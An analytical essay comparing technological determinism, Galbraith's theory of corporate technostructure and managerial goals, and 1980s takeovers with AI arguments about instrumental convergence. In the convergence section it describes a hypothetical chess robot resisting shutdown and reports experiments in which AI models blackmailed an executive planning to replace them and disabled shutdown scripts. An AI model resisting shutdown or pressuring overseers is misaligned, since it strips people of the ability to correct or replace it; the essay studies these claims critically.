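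Marx called this error reification, which means treating a relation between people as a thing with its own power. He worried about the political effect, because the word becomes a "mask" for the people responsible and readers conclude that nobody can do anything. He criticized Ellul in particular for a concept so broad that it covered every act of making or doing and had little specifiable meaning. Matlack describes the same unease much earlier, at a 1962 conference where the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of an essay by Ellul but complained that Ellul made technology "a Frankenstein's monster".

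The history of the SST supports Marx. Its advocates included Boeing, aviation officials, trade unions and the two senators from Boeing's home state of Washington. Those who stopped it included Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin and environmental groups. A historian could tell the whole story through the actions of people and organizations, without describing technique as doing anything.

Heystee replies that Ellul did not mean such phrases literally. On this reading, technique exists only in what people and their machines do, and Heystee rewrites many of Ellul's sentences so that people do the acting. This is a fair answer to the charge that Ellul believed in a monster. But if only people act, Ellul needs another explanation for why they all act in the same way. Heystee points to education, which trains accountants, doctors and factory workers to value efficiency. That would explain why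 many people like efficient methods, but not why people who dislike them have to adopt them anyway.

### Competition as the missing mechanism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that military and economic competition select for effective techniques, much as natural selection favours some animals over others. Governments and companies may choose their methods for any reason, but those with effective methods grow richer or stronger, and the others copy them, go bankrupt or lose their independence. Eventually most survivors use similar methods, even if none of them wanted that result.

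Nineteenth-century Japan shows how this can happen. American warships forced the country to open its ports in the 1850s. After 1868 a new government built railways, factories and a conscript army, largely to prevent Western powers from dominating Japan. Its leaders made real choices and argued bitterly about them, but few of the options would have kept the country independent.

Dafoe's account answers Marx's objection, because everyone who acts in it is a person or an organization. It also gives a reason, missing from Ellul's argument, why people who choose a less efficient method cannot keep to it. The early history of the computer fits Dafoe's account too. Elwell writes in *The Technological System*, another chapter of his book, that the first computers came out of military needs in the Second World War, especially calculating the paths of artillery shells. He thinks Ellul gave too little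 weight to what governments and companies wanted.

This revision narrows the theory. Dafoe thought that such pressures show most clearly over long periods and across many societies, while politics may matter more in a single decision. The argument also risks becoming circular, since anyone can call a technique effective because it survived. To test the theory, one has to say in advance what advantage a technique will give, and to whom.

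On Dafoe's account, Ellul's claim that people have no choice would be roughly true under these conditions:

- There are several independent rivals, and nobody above them can enforce a common limit.
- The technique gives its user a large advantage over the others, and the user can keep most of the benefit.
- A rival that falls behind soon loses something it cannot do without, such as its income or its independence.
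- Those who refuse cannot protect themselves in some other way, for instance with subsidies or an alliance.

The SST did not meet these conditions. Airlines that flew the slower 747 did well, and the United States lost little by leaving supersonic travel to Concorde. A cooler climate would benefit every country, including those that paid nothing for it. Drug companies that wanted to sell vaccines in the same country had to satisfy the same regulator, so none could gain by ignoring the rules. Germany was worse off for closing its reactors, but no neighbour could conquer it as a result.

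So Dafoe could have predicted most of the refusals that count against Ellul. They are poor evidence about what happens when a technique gives one rival a decisive advantage. AI may be closer to that case. AI Impacts expects companies to keep more of the value of AI than they could of nuclear power or geoengineering. It also notes that shared limits may be hard to enforce, because a data centre training a dangerous system can look like one updating a search engine.

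### Has the future that Bostrom fears already arrived?

Heystee uses Ellul to criticize the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue a goal that conflicts with human ends, and that people could not outwit it. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips turns the whole planet into a paperclip factory.

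Heystee thinks that people who worry about this have overlooked that modern society is already out of control. He calls something out of control if it acts against human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to realign it with them. He argues that modern society fits this definition because it is organized for maximum efficiency and not for human ends. Bostrom sees the danger in a particular machine, which people might confine or reprogram. Heystee answers that the drive for efficiency runs through the whole of society and that no one can switch it off.

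Even on Heystee's own definition, an arrangement that is "not organized for human ends" is not necessarily "out of control", because it can serve people's interests without aiming at them. A baker who cares only about profit still feeds the town. It is also hard to see how efficiency could be the only end, because a method has to be efficient at producing something, and somebody usually wants that thing. If the factory owner wants it and the workers don't, the workers have lost control to the owner.

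Heystee's best reply is that schools and workplaces teach people to want what efficient methods can provide, so their satisfaction proves little. This is close to what Winner called reverse adaptation, and it may well happen. To show that it does, Heystee would need cases that record what people wanted before and how their wants changed, but he gives none. His account is also hard to reconcile with his definition. He says that most people contribute willingly and that technique does not oppose them, which is why he avoids the word "rogue". If people willingly take part in something that gives them what they want, he needs a further argument to show that it goes against their purposes.

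He also has to show that there is no obvious way to reverse course. He says that the forces behind AI do not respond to calls for a pause, although OpenAI did pause some of its training for two weeks in 2026. He traces image recognition and language software to the technical problem of handling large amounts of data and plays down financial motives, but Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI suggests that money mattered a good deal. In a footnote he concedes that Ellul thought society could change direction if enough individuals took a stand. Opponents of the SST and of German nuclear power succeeded in this way.

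The comparison with Bostrom is also limited, because a superintelligent machine might foresee and prevent an attempt to stop it. Boeing and its allies had money, lobbyists and the president's support, and they still lost in the House by eleven votes.

A narrower version of Heystee's claim is more convincing. If companies or countries believe they must build powerful AI before their rivals do, people could lose the ability to stop building it well before any machine resists them. Heystee himself notes that the Center for AI Safety, one of the groups he criticizes, expects the pursuit of efficiency to guide AI development even at the expense of human safety. So these groups do not seem to have overlooked the present danger, at least where it comes from competition.

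## The Ford Mustang and Galbraith's technostructure

Galbraith (1967), in *The New Industrial State*, used Ford's first car and the Mustang to explain why large companies try to control their markets and why power inside them passes to specialists. Henry Ford and his partners founded the Ford Motor Company in June 1903 and had a car on sale by October. They raised $28,000 in cash and employed about 125 men. The company introduced the Mustang in the spring of 1964, after three and a half years of preparation. By then it had 317,000 employees and about $6 billion in assets, and it had spent $9 million on engineering and styling the car and $50 million on the tools to make it.

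Galbraith thought that the largest American companies had escaped much of the pressure of competition, which Allan Dafoe later argued forces companies to adopt whatever methods work best. Galbraith divided the economy into a market system of farms, shops and small firms, which take the prices they are offered, and a "planning system" of roughly a thousand corporations that made more than half of all industrial goods. He revised *The New Industrial State* several times, and the 2007 Princeton edition has figures up to 1977.

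### Why a complicated car needs a plan

Galbraith defines technology as the systematic application of scientific or other organized knowledge to practical tasks. No science covers a car as a whole. Metallurgists understand the metal in an engine block and chemists understand paint, so a company can use their knowledge only after dividing the car into parts that are each small enough for one kind of specialist.

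This division takes time. Workers on the 1903 Ford could fetch ordinary steel from a warehouse in the morning and shape it that afternoon. For a modern car, designers or a laboratory had to specify the steel before the company could order it from a mill, obtain the right machines and test the result. This process tied up money for years and committed it to one product. The Dodge brothers, whose machine shop made the engine and chassis of the first Ford, could have switched to steam power in a few hours. Ford settled the Mustang's design about eighteen months before the car went on sale, and any large change after that would have meant redoing much of the work.

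Mistakes therefore became much more expensive. Early Fords had brakes that did not work, and a Los Angeles dealer complained about the steering, but the company soon fixed these faults. Fixing the Mustang would have cost more. Ford had to do what Galbraith called planning, which meant predicting in 1962 what materials would cost and what drivers would want in 1964, and then doing whatever it could to make those predictions come true.

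The Mustang fits Galbraith's argument less well than he thought. Ford took much of the Mustang's machinery from the Falcon, a small car it already made, so the parts were less specialized than he claimed. Ford also expected to sell about 100,000 Mustangs in the first year and sold more than 400,000. Galbraith mentions only that the plan was too modest, but a company that misjudges demand by a factor of four does not control it. He also exaggerates the contrast with 1903 by comparing a new company with one of the largest in the world. Still, two new Ford models cost about $600 million in 1977, and inflation explains only part of the increase since the Mustang.

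### How specialists gain power

Planning requires engineers, but also people who can forecast sales, arrange supplies and deal with the government. No single person knows enough to check all their work, so they decide in committees, where they pool information and learn whose judgement to trust. Galbraith's technostructure includes everyone who contributes knowledge to these decisions, from the most senior officials down to those just above routine office and factory workers.

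Galbraith illustrated the process with an imaginary toaster that burns a message or picture onto the bread. A junior employee in product development might suggest it. Engineers would work out whether the company could make it and at what cost, and market researchers would judge whether it would sell. An executive would not overrule these specialists if they advised against the toaster, and if they favored it, he would not want to be blamed for missing the opportunity. By the time he approved it, the specialists would already have made the decision.

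An executive who wants to reverse a group's decision needs other specialists to tell him it is wrong, so the power stays with specialists. Galbraith had learned this when he ran American price controls early in the Second World War. Lawyers, economists, accountants and people who knew the industry had worked on each proposed price before it reached him. Investigating a single price would have taken hours or days, and his staff would have made a dozen more decisions in the meantime.

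Shareholders know even less about the business. Berle and Means had shown how shareholders lost control to managers, and Galbraith added that a successful company hardly needs their money. American businesses saved $198 billion in 1976, while individuals saved $78 billion. A company that pays for new factories out of its own profits does not have to answer a banker's questions or persuade anyone to buy new shares. Galbraith thought that bankers and shareholders would intervene again only if earnings failed, a belief that the takeovers of the 1980s would test.

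Galbraith enjoyed the ceremonies that hid managers' control of the corporation. At a Senate hearing in 1957, Senator Estes Kefauver said that the directors of Bethlehem Steel had paid themselves about $6.5 million the year before. The company's president objected to this wording, and was happier when Kefauver said that the stockholders had approved the payment. More than 100,000 stockholders had given their votes to a committee of managers, who used them to elect a board made up entirely of managers.

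In *Professor Galbraith and American Capitalism* (1968), the Marxist political theorist Ralph Miliband accepted that corporations were powerful but called the technostructure "unmitigated nonsense". He argued that experts work out how to carry out a policy but do not decide it. He also cited *Fortune* magazine's finding that individuals or single families controlled about 150 of the 500 largest industrial companies.

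Ford's case supports Miliband's argument. In 1964 the company's chief executive was Henry Ford II, the founder's grandson, and the Ford family had 40 per cent of the votes. Galbraith said that such heirs earned their influence by joining the technostructure, but a chief executive with that many votes behind him had more power than an ordinary committee member.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether an executive is only ratifying decisions. One who never overrules his committees may be powerless, or his subordinates may propose only what they expect him to like. Galbraith admitted that leaders choose the members of these groups and assign their tasks, which gives them a great deal of power even if they cannot design an engine. His examples show that specialists can shape or block many decisions because executives depend on information they cannot check, but not that specialists decide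 the company's purpose.

### Why employees adopt the company's goals

If hundreds of people share in decisions, something has to keep them working towards the same end. Galbraith listed four reasons people serve an organization: compulsion, pay, identification and adaptation. In identification, people replace their own goals with the organization's because they come to think the organization's goals are better. In adaptation, they serve the organization because they hope to bring its goals closer to their own.

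Compulsion rules out identification and adaptation, because people who are forced to accept a goal are unlikely to prefer it or think they can change it. Very low pay has a similar effect if the alternative is hunger. Galbraith believed that rising incomes had removed this obstacle for most people in large companies, and that above a certain level more pay brought little extra effort.

He took the conditions for identification from *Organizations* (1958), by the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon. People identify more strongly with a group when:

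- they believe that its members share its goals;
- it has high prestige;
- its members deal with one another often;
- it satisfies many of their needs;
- they compete little with one another.

Galbraith thought that a large corporation met all five, especially near the top. One study of 221 executives and managers found the average executive spent six of his eight office hours talking with other executives. Colleagues were rivals, but a growing company could promote many of them. On executives' other needs, one vice president said that he had lost two wives to his job and would probably accept the same loss again.

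Adaptation is also strongest near the top, where people have the most influence, but Galbraith thought it worked at lower levels too because people see their own department as the centre of the company. Accountants see accounting this way, so a small change there feels to them like real power.

Most of this evidence comes from executives who stayed and succeeded, and people who disliked the life had probably left. Executives are also unlikely to tell an interviewer that they work mainly for money. Miliband pointed out that the chairman of General Motors owned only 0.017 per cent of its stock, but his stake was worth about $3.9 million. The chairman could identify sincerely with the company and still care a great deal about its profits.

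Galbraith extended the argument to society with his principle of consistency, which holds that the goals of individuals, organizations and society must be compatible, and so must the motives for pursuing them. A feudal lord whom the king compelled to fight had to compel his own men, since he had no wages to offer them. Similarly, an engineer will identify with a company only if its work seems to serve a social purpose, such as beating the Russians in space.

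The technostructure's goals also influence society's. The technostructure gains from growth, because a growing company has more jobs and promotions to offer, and its members come to believe that growth is good for everyone. Galbraith thought this was why people treated a rising national product as progress, even when part of the rise came from cigarettes that caused cancer. This resembles the school that comes to value test scores because it has a machine to mark them, except that here a whole society has changed its goals.

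But a match between the goals does not show which came first. After the mass unemployment of the 1930s, voters had their own reasons to want growth. Galbraith accepted that society also imposes goals on corporations, which makes his principle more plausible but harder to test, since influence in either direction would fit it.

### Three ways out of the market

A company that has committed years of work to one product can lose everything if the price of steel doubles or customers change their minds. Galbraith described three ways to reduce this danger.

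A company can replace a market by buying its supplier or its sales outlets, which economists call vertical integration. An oil company with its own wells no longer has to worry about the price of crude oil. It still has to buy drilling equipment, but a change in the price of equipment matters much less.

A firm can also control a market through its size. A Wisconsin dairy farmer cannot affect the price of fertilizer, because the seller hardly notices whether he buys it. A decision by General Motors not to buy could ruin a supplier, and the company could threaten to make the part itself. Its few rival carmakers had good reason not to start a price war, because General Motors was the most likely to survive one.

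The third method is to suspend the market with long contracts that fix prices and quantities. Such contracts let two large companies remove much of each other's uncertainty. The government can do even more. It guaranteed prices and orders to weapons manufacturers and often paid for their research, so Galbraith concluded that the most advanced industries were also the most fully planned. He wrote that "the enemy of the market is not ideology but the engineer", and he saw the same pressures in the Soviet Union.

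Size helps a company even when its planning fails. General Dynamics lost $425 million on passenger jets built by its Convair division around 1960, but it narrowly survived because it also sold missiles, submarines and telephones.

### Who decides what people buy

None of this helps if the public refuses to buy the product. In what Galbraith called the "accepted sequence", consumers decide what they want and show it through their purchases in the market, and companies respond by making it. In his "revised sequence", a company decides what to make and then uses design, packaging and advertising to persuade people to want it.

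Galbraith thought wealth made this persuasion possible. A hungry person will spend his last dollar on food whatever the advertisements promise, but someone with plenty to eat can be talked into an electric razor or toothbrush. Galbraith said the two sequences exist side by side, and admitted that persuasion sometimes fails, as it did when buyers rejected the Edsel, a car Ford introduced in 1957. He thought the Edsel was famous because such failures were rare, but he never counted how many new products failed.

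Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, attacked the book in *The Public Interest* in 1967. By Galbraith's account, in a 1985 introduction, Solow thought it was a mistake to try to replace the whole framework of economics, and that economists were "determined little thinkers" who rightly worked on smaller questions. Solow also argued that companies still largely maximized profits, and that rival advertising campaigns cancelled each other out. If Hertz and Avis both advertise, each may only be preventing the other from taking its customers, while the public decides for itself how much to spend on renting cars.

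Galbraith answered that working on small questions was no excuse for leaving large errors alone. He replied that if Solow were right about advertising, cigarette and whiskey advertisements would not affect how much people smoked and drank. He argued in the book that if advertising can move customers between companies, it can also move them between kinds of products. Even a company that made every car in the country would have to advertise, or people might spend their money on something else.

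This is a good reply to the claim that advertising must cancel out, but it does not show how much advertising increases total sales, or whether a company can predict the increase well enough to plan around it. The cigarette example does not clearly support either economist. Congress banned cigarette commercials on American radio and television from January 1971, and consumption per adult rose slightly over the next two years. But the ban also led broadcasters to drop most of their free anti-smoking messages, and tobacco companies could still advertise in print.

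### The largest companies after 1976

Galbraith made two claims about the largest companies that could be checked against later events: that they almost never lose money, and that they keep their rankings, with few changes among the top ten. From 1954 to 1976, no more than five of the hundred largest industrial companies lost money in any year, and in seven of those years none did. Only four lost money in 1974 and three in 1975, despite a severe recession.

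The first claim soon failed in the industry he had used as his main example. Imports rose from about 15 per cent of American car sales in 1970 to more than a quarter in 1980. That year General Motors lost $763 million, its first annual loss since 1921, while Ford lost about $1.5 billion and Chrysler $1.7 billion. A deep recession followed, and unemployment reached 10.8 per cent at the end of 1982. Galbraith had noted that U.S. Steel had gone a quarter of a century without a loss, but in 1983 it lost more than $1 billion.

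The record on rank is more mixed. Only about 60 of the 500 companies on *Fortune*'s first list, in 1955, were still on it sixty years later. Some of the others had merged and continued under new names, and *Fortune* had added banks, shops and other service companies to the list in 1995. Yet Exxon, General Motors and Ford, the three largest industrial companies of 1976, were among the ten largest American companies in 2015. So Galbraith was nearly right about the very largest companies, although General Motors had gone bankrupt in 2009 and survived with government money.

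In his 1985 introduction, Galbraith admitted that he had not foreseen Japanese competition or the recession of 1981–82. He also admitted that he had been wrong to treat the technostructure as reliably competent, because an old organization can come to promote people who resemble its managers and to regard whatever it did in the past as wisdom. This seriously changes the theory, which had based the specialists' power on knowledge that nobody else had. He now accepted that they could keep that power after their knowledge was out of date.

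His son James K. Galbraith, also an economist, defended the book on its fiftieth anniversary in The Nation's *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic*. He argued that Japan's success did not show that free markets rule, because Japan had its own planning system, which joined the government to networks of large companies. Under President Reagan, the United States also intervened in the market by negotiating "voluntary" limits on Japanese exports, starting at 1.68 million cars a year in 1981. James K. Galbraith called the outcome a managed defeat and thought an unmanaged one would have been far worse.

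He is right that governments and large organizations shaped the outcome. But his father had claimed that large companies could control their prices and sales, and General Motors could not do so once customers could buy a Toyota instead. Two planning systems that compete for the same buyers can put each other under the pressure that both were built to avoid. This defence is also hard to disprove, because it attributes both Japan's gains and America's losses to planners.

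The Nation's essay blames the slump on Paul Volcker, chairman of the Federal Reserve, who raised interest rates to about 20 per cent. According to James K. Galbraith, the book's only failing here was his father's confidence that no government would be crazy enough to do this. The failing is more serious than he suggests, because it undermines his father's argument that the state stabilizes demand because large companies need it to. Volcker's policy showed that public officials could withdraw this support and the technostructure could not prevent them.

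The essay is least persuasive on Bill Gates. It says Microsoft used him as an appealing public image while large committees made its products. Committees may well have written the software, but Gates ran the company and owned almost half of it when it went public in 1986. He had the power of an old-fashioned owner in an industry as technically complicated as any Galbraith described. So a company can depend on specialists without being run by them, at least while one person has the votes to dismiss its managers.

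## Survival, growth and autonomy compared with instrumental convergence

A company's managers and specialists have some freedom to choose its goals when no owner has the votes to dismiss them. Galbraith thought that, whatever the company made, they would generally first protect it from outsiders and then make it grow. Writers on AI have made the similar-sounding prediction that intelligent agents with very different goals will tend to protect themselves and gather resources. But the two predictions rest on different reasons, so the behaviour of companies may be weak evidence of how machines will behave.

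### What managers want from a company

The specialists' first concern is to keep bankers and shareholders from interfering, so in Galbraith's account the company must earn enough to pay its usual dividend and finance its own investment. He observed that fights for control of large companies took place almost entirely in those with losses or poor, irregular earnings. (Rockefeller's campaign at Standard Oil of Indiana was an exception, because that company was profitable and the dispute was about its chairman's part in an oil scandal.)

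Above this minimum, higher earnings do little for the people who make the decisions. They can lose their jobs after a heavy loss, while most of an unusually large profit goes to shareholders, so they have good reason to turn down a risky project even if its average return is high. Galbraith thought this concern for autonomy also explained why executives of very profitable companies were so alarmed by government regulation, which threatened their independence more than their income.

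Once earnings are safe, the main goal is the fastest possible growth in sales. Growth brings promotions and protects against contraction, which is especially painful for a company with many specialists. A factory can lay off assembly workers and call them back later, but engineers and managers work in groups, and dismissing a few can spoil the work of the rest. The people deciding on the cuts would also be dismissing their own colleagues. Companies therefore sometimes accept work that barely pays, just to keep their staff together.

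Managers' next goals are technical achievement and a rising dividend. New technology brings jobs and prestige to technologists, but if research threatens the minimum level of earnings, managers drop it or get the government to pay. Rising dividends fit a traditional idea of success and, in companies somewhat smaller than the giants, help discourage takeover bids. Managers may also support schools, medical research or a political party, as long as this doesn't interfere with earnings or growth.

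Galbraith's main statistical evidence was a 1968 study by Joseph Monsen, John Chiu and David Cooley of large companies from 1952 to 1963. Companies under full management control earned consistently lower returns on their capital than those in which owners had a substantial stake. This fits his theory, but it would also be expected if managers were merely less careful with money, or if families had kept the most profitable businesses.

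The economist Shorey Peterson objected that growth must be paid for out of profits, so in practice it hardly matters whether managers pursue growth or profit. Galbraith replied that over any given period the prices and costs that maximize growth differ from those that maximize profit.

### A company that maximizes sales

The economist William Baumol had described such a company in *Business Behavior, Value and Growth* (1959). Its managers try to maximize revenue while keeping profit high enough to satisfy shareholders.

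Suppose a company has to lower its price to sell more, so that it sells *q* units at 100 − *q* dollars each. Its revenue is then 100*q* − *q*² dollars, and its costs are 20*q* + 600 dollars. Profit is revenue minus cost, or 80*q* − *q*² − 600. This equals 1,000 − (*q* − 40)², so profit is highest at 40 units.

| Units sold | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $60 | $2,400 | $1,000 |
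| 45 | $55 | $2,475 | $975 |
| 50 | $50 | $2,500 | $900 |

If shareholders insist on a profit of at least $975, the managers can choose 45 units and collect an extra $75 in revenue. If shareholders raise the floor to $1,000, only 40 units will satisfy them, and the managers have to behave exactly as if they cared only about profit. With a floor of $900 or less, they would choose 50 units. They would not produce more, because the lower price needed to sell the extra units would reduce revenue.

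Profit changes very little near its peak, so the managers can sell 12.5 per cent more units by accepting 2.5 per cent less profit. A shareholder who saw a profit of $975 could hardly tell whether the managers had chosen it or made a small mistake. This is one reason Peterson's objection is hard to settle from a company's accounts.

A change in overheads would be more revealing. Suppose rent goes up by $20. A company that maximizes profit still sells 40 units, because the rent is the same at every level of output. But the company with a $975 floor now has only $5 of profit to spare, so its managers have to cut output from 45 units to about 42. If companies regularly responded to higher overheads this way, that would be good evidence for Baumol's theory.

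The example covers a single period and leaves out risk, which Galbraith thought was an important reason for managers not to maximize profit. But it shows that managers' freedom depends on people outside the company, because shareholders who can enforce a high enough floor leave managers no choice.

### From any goal to the same means

In the AI literature, the argument starts with a single agent with a goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explained these tendencies using the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players.

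The robot compares possible futures by the number of chess games it expects to win in each. It wins none if somebody unplugs it, so plans that keep it running score higher, and its designers never had to give it a separate survival goal. The same comparison favours getting more computing power and money for chess tutors, and nothing in the goal counts against stealing them. If someone tried to make the robot play checkers as well, it would resist, because it would have less time for chess and expect to win fewer games.

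Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into a general thesis called instrumental convergence. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means. The thesis is that some instrumental goals would help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and more resources. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so we can't assume that a very intelligent machine would have only sensible goals.

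He avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, whatever their other goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom thought that keeping the same goal could matter more than survival for software. A program that can copy itself may lose little if one copy stops, as long as another continues with the same goal. But an agent might deliberately change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Omohundro added that a system facing destruction might accept changes that preserve some of its original goals, much as a company short of cash accepts a banker's conditions.

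The table compares the two theories.

| Who seeks it | What they seek | Why | Means or end | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in a large company | A secure minimum of earnings | Keeps lenders and shareholders from interfering | A means to autonomy | Matters little once it is secure |
| Specialists in a large company | Growth in sales | Brings promotions and avoids dismissals | An end for the company, but partly a means for its staff | The need for minimum earnings |
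| Specialists in a large company | Technical achievement | Brings jobs and prestige to technologists | Partly an end in itself | Must not endanger earnings or growth |
| An agent with a final goal | Survival | It can do more for the goal if it still exists | A means | Some goals are better served by shutting down |
| An agent with a final goal | The same final goal | A later self with other goals would not pursue this one | A means | Bargains, threats, and goals about its own goals |
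| An agent with a final goal | Resources and better technology | They help with most projects | A means | Cost and powerful rivals |

### Why the resemblance is misleading

In Galbraith's theory, a company's goals come from what its staff want for themselves and what they have come to want for the company. The staff protect their power to make decisions, which they can use to change the company's goals, whereas an agent of the kind Bostrom describes protects its goal from change.

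The difference becomes visible when an organization achieves its founding goal. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the organization now called the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio. After Jonas Salk's vaccine proved effective in 1955, its leaders kept it open and turned to birth defects. An agent whose only final goal was to defeat polio would have resisted any change of goal while the disease was still spreading, and would have had little reason to continue once it was gone. The interests and habits of an existing organization explain the leaders' decision more easily than a fixed goal does, though they could fairly reply that they had always cared about children's health and that polio was only their first project.

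Organizations do sometimes close on purpose. Charles Feeney, who made his fortune from duty-free shops, wanted to give it away in his lifetime. His foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies, closed in 2020 after making grants of about $8 billion, even though its staff lost their jobs as a result. The founder's clear goal outweighed employees' usual interest in keeping an organization open.

Galbraith's managers also treat earnings as a threshold to meet, not something to maximize. Bostrom argued that an agent might keep using resources even when its goal looks limited. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the agent would continue as long as checking had no downside and it had no better option. Managers with secure earnings do have a better option, which is to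 spend the surplus on growth. Growth is therefore the closest a company comes to the unlimited pursuit of resources, but even growth has to stop where it endangers earnings.

Unlike the chess robot's processors, the members of a company can also resign if they object to what it is doing. In 1957 eight scientists and engineers, including Robert Noyce, resigned from William Shockley's transistor company in California and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Shockley's company never recovered, and Noyce later left Fairchild and co-founded Intel. A very large corporation can replace eight people more easily, but its managers still have to offer goals and conditions that their colleagues will accept. Galbraith noted that morale falls sharply when the people in control loot a company.

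The two theories also differ on technology. An agent with a final goal would replace any of its own parts with something that worked better, but specialists have no such reason to replace themselves. Galbraith expected them to welcome automation on the factory floor, partly because it leaves fewer workers who might strike. But his theory implies that they would be much slower to automate engineering or management, a distinction that owners who wanted only profit would not make.

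### The formal case for convergence and its critics

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of the instrumental convergence thesis mathematically. They defined power roughly as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and showed that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping more options open is optimal for most goals.

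Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. We know nothing about its goal, so we give each outcome a random value from the same distribution. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, and three of them require the agent to stay on, so staying on is the right choice for three quarters of the possible goals.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires and asks whether it would be more likely to make some choices than others. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

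This is compatible with the example, where staying on also gives the agent more choices later. Survival is a convergent means only when it keeps useful options open. If the agent were choosing only between one certain future in which it exists and another in which it doesn't, with no choices afterwards, random desires would favour neither.

Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. A billion dollars would help with many of his projects, but he does not try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop advanced technology first. Bostrom accepted that drawbacks and rivals limit what agents pursue, so he and Gallow disagree largely about how often the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

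Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis but thinks it may not predict much, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical, and argues that neither the leading informal defences nor theorems like Turner's support a version strong enough to show that AI poses an existential risk.

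These arguments all assume an agent that can consider actions in the wider world. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves it searches, so more computing power would never lead it to stop people from unplugging it. This is right about ordinary chess programs, but it does not apply to a system that people have built to write software, send messages and manage its own work, because such a system can already act in the wider world.

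Experiments with systems of this kind have produced some of the predicted behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several developers, acting as an email assistant in a fictional company, sometimes blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them, and Palisade Research found that some models disabled a script that would have shut them down before they finished their tasks. The rate depended heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions, so the tests show that such behaviour is possible but not that it follows from almost any goal.

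### What companies can tell us about machines

Companies are good evidence that an organization can protect itself and expand even if nobody designed it to. They are much weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, because at least two other explanations could account for this behavior. Their staff want secure jobs and promotions, and would want these whatever the company made. Companies that fail to protect themselves also tend to disappear, so the old and large ones we can study are mostly those that protected themselves.

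Organizations match the theory of instrumental convergence least on goal preservation, where its formal support is strongest. Of the tendencies on Bostrom's list, Gallow finds a general bias only towards keeping the same desires, but organizations often change their goals when survival requires it. Old companies illustrate survival well, but Gallow finds no general bias towards it.

Separating these explanations would require an organization with a definite goal and few people whose careers depend on the organization. A company that handed most of its specialists' work to AI systems might come close, because it would have fewer managers who gained from growth and fewer employees who could resign in protest. Galbraith's reasons for expecting it to grow would then be weaker. How well the argument about the chess robot applied would depend on what goal the owners gave the systems and how literally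 the systems pursued it.

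## The takeovers of the 1980s and the return of the shareholder

In the ten years after 1978, investors bought many large, profitable companies against their managers' wishes. This should not have been possible if managers of large companies earning their usual profit were as secure as Galbraith believed. As The Nation recounts, he held that once control passes to the organization it passes completely, and in 1978 he still thought financiers were losing their power to decide which companies survived. By the 1990s even managers commonly said that a company should maximize returns to its shareholders, the doctrine of shareholder value.

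### How outsiders could remove managers

In 1965, two years before *The New Industrial State* came out, the American legal scholar Henry Manne had already argued that bad management lowers a company's share price, which gives outsiders a reason to buy the company and run it better. He called this competition to run companies the market for corporate control.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares trading at $10, and an investor thinks they would be worth $16 under better managers. He offers $14. If all the shareholders accept, they gain $400 million and he gains $200 million. The old managers lose their jobs, so managers elsewhere have a reason to keep their companies' share prices high. In Baumol's model, the threat of a takeover would raise the minimum profit managers must earn.

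The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart found a flaw in this argument in 1980. A shareholder who expects the new owner's improvements to make the shares worth $16 soon should refuse $14 and wait. If everyone waits, the bid fails. Bidders partly got around this with mergers that forced the remaining shareholders to sell, but the problem helps explain why they had to offer so much more than the market price.

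In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave economists a way to describe the conflict. Their term "agency costs" covers the money owners spend on watching managers, the money managers spend on showing they can be trusted, and the losses that remain despite both. A manager who owns the whole company bears the full cost when it buys him a $10 million jet. If he has sold 95 per cent of the shares, the jet costs him only $500,000, so he may buy it even if it is worth far less than $10 million to him. Investors expect this and pay less for the shares.

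Bidders also needed money. The Los Angeles Times' *No Big Deal to KKR* reported that in the 1970s nobody thought the investment firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts (KKR) could finance a $100 million purchase. In the 1980s the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert popularized junk bonds, which pay high interest because the borrower may well default. By 1986 KKR could buy the food company Beatrice for $6.1 billion.

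KKR specialized in leveraged buyouts, in which investors borrow most of the price and take the company off the stock exchange. If the investor in the example borrowed $1.2 billion of the $1.4 billion he needed, and the company proved to be worth $1.6 billion, he would double his own $200 million, before interest. If it proved to be worth only $1.2 billion, he would lose the full $200 million.

Jensen argued in 1986 that the debt itself was useful because it forced managers to pay out cash they would otherwise waste on unprofitable growth. Managers can cut a dividend when they would rather spend the money on something else, but a company that misses an interest payment can go bankrupt. The managers he described were much like Galbraith's, but he thought investors could change how they behaved.

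### The sale of RJR Nabisco

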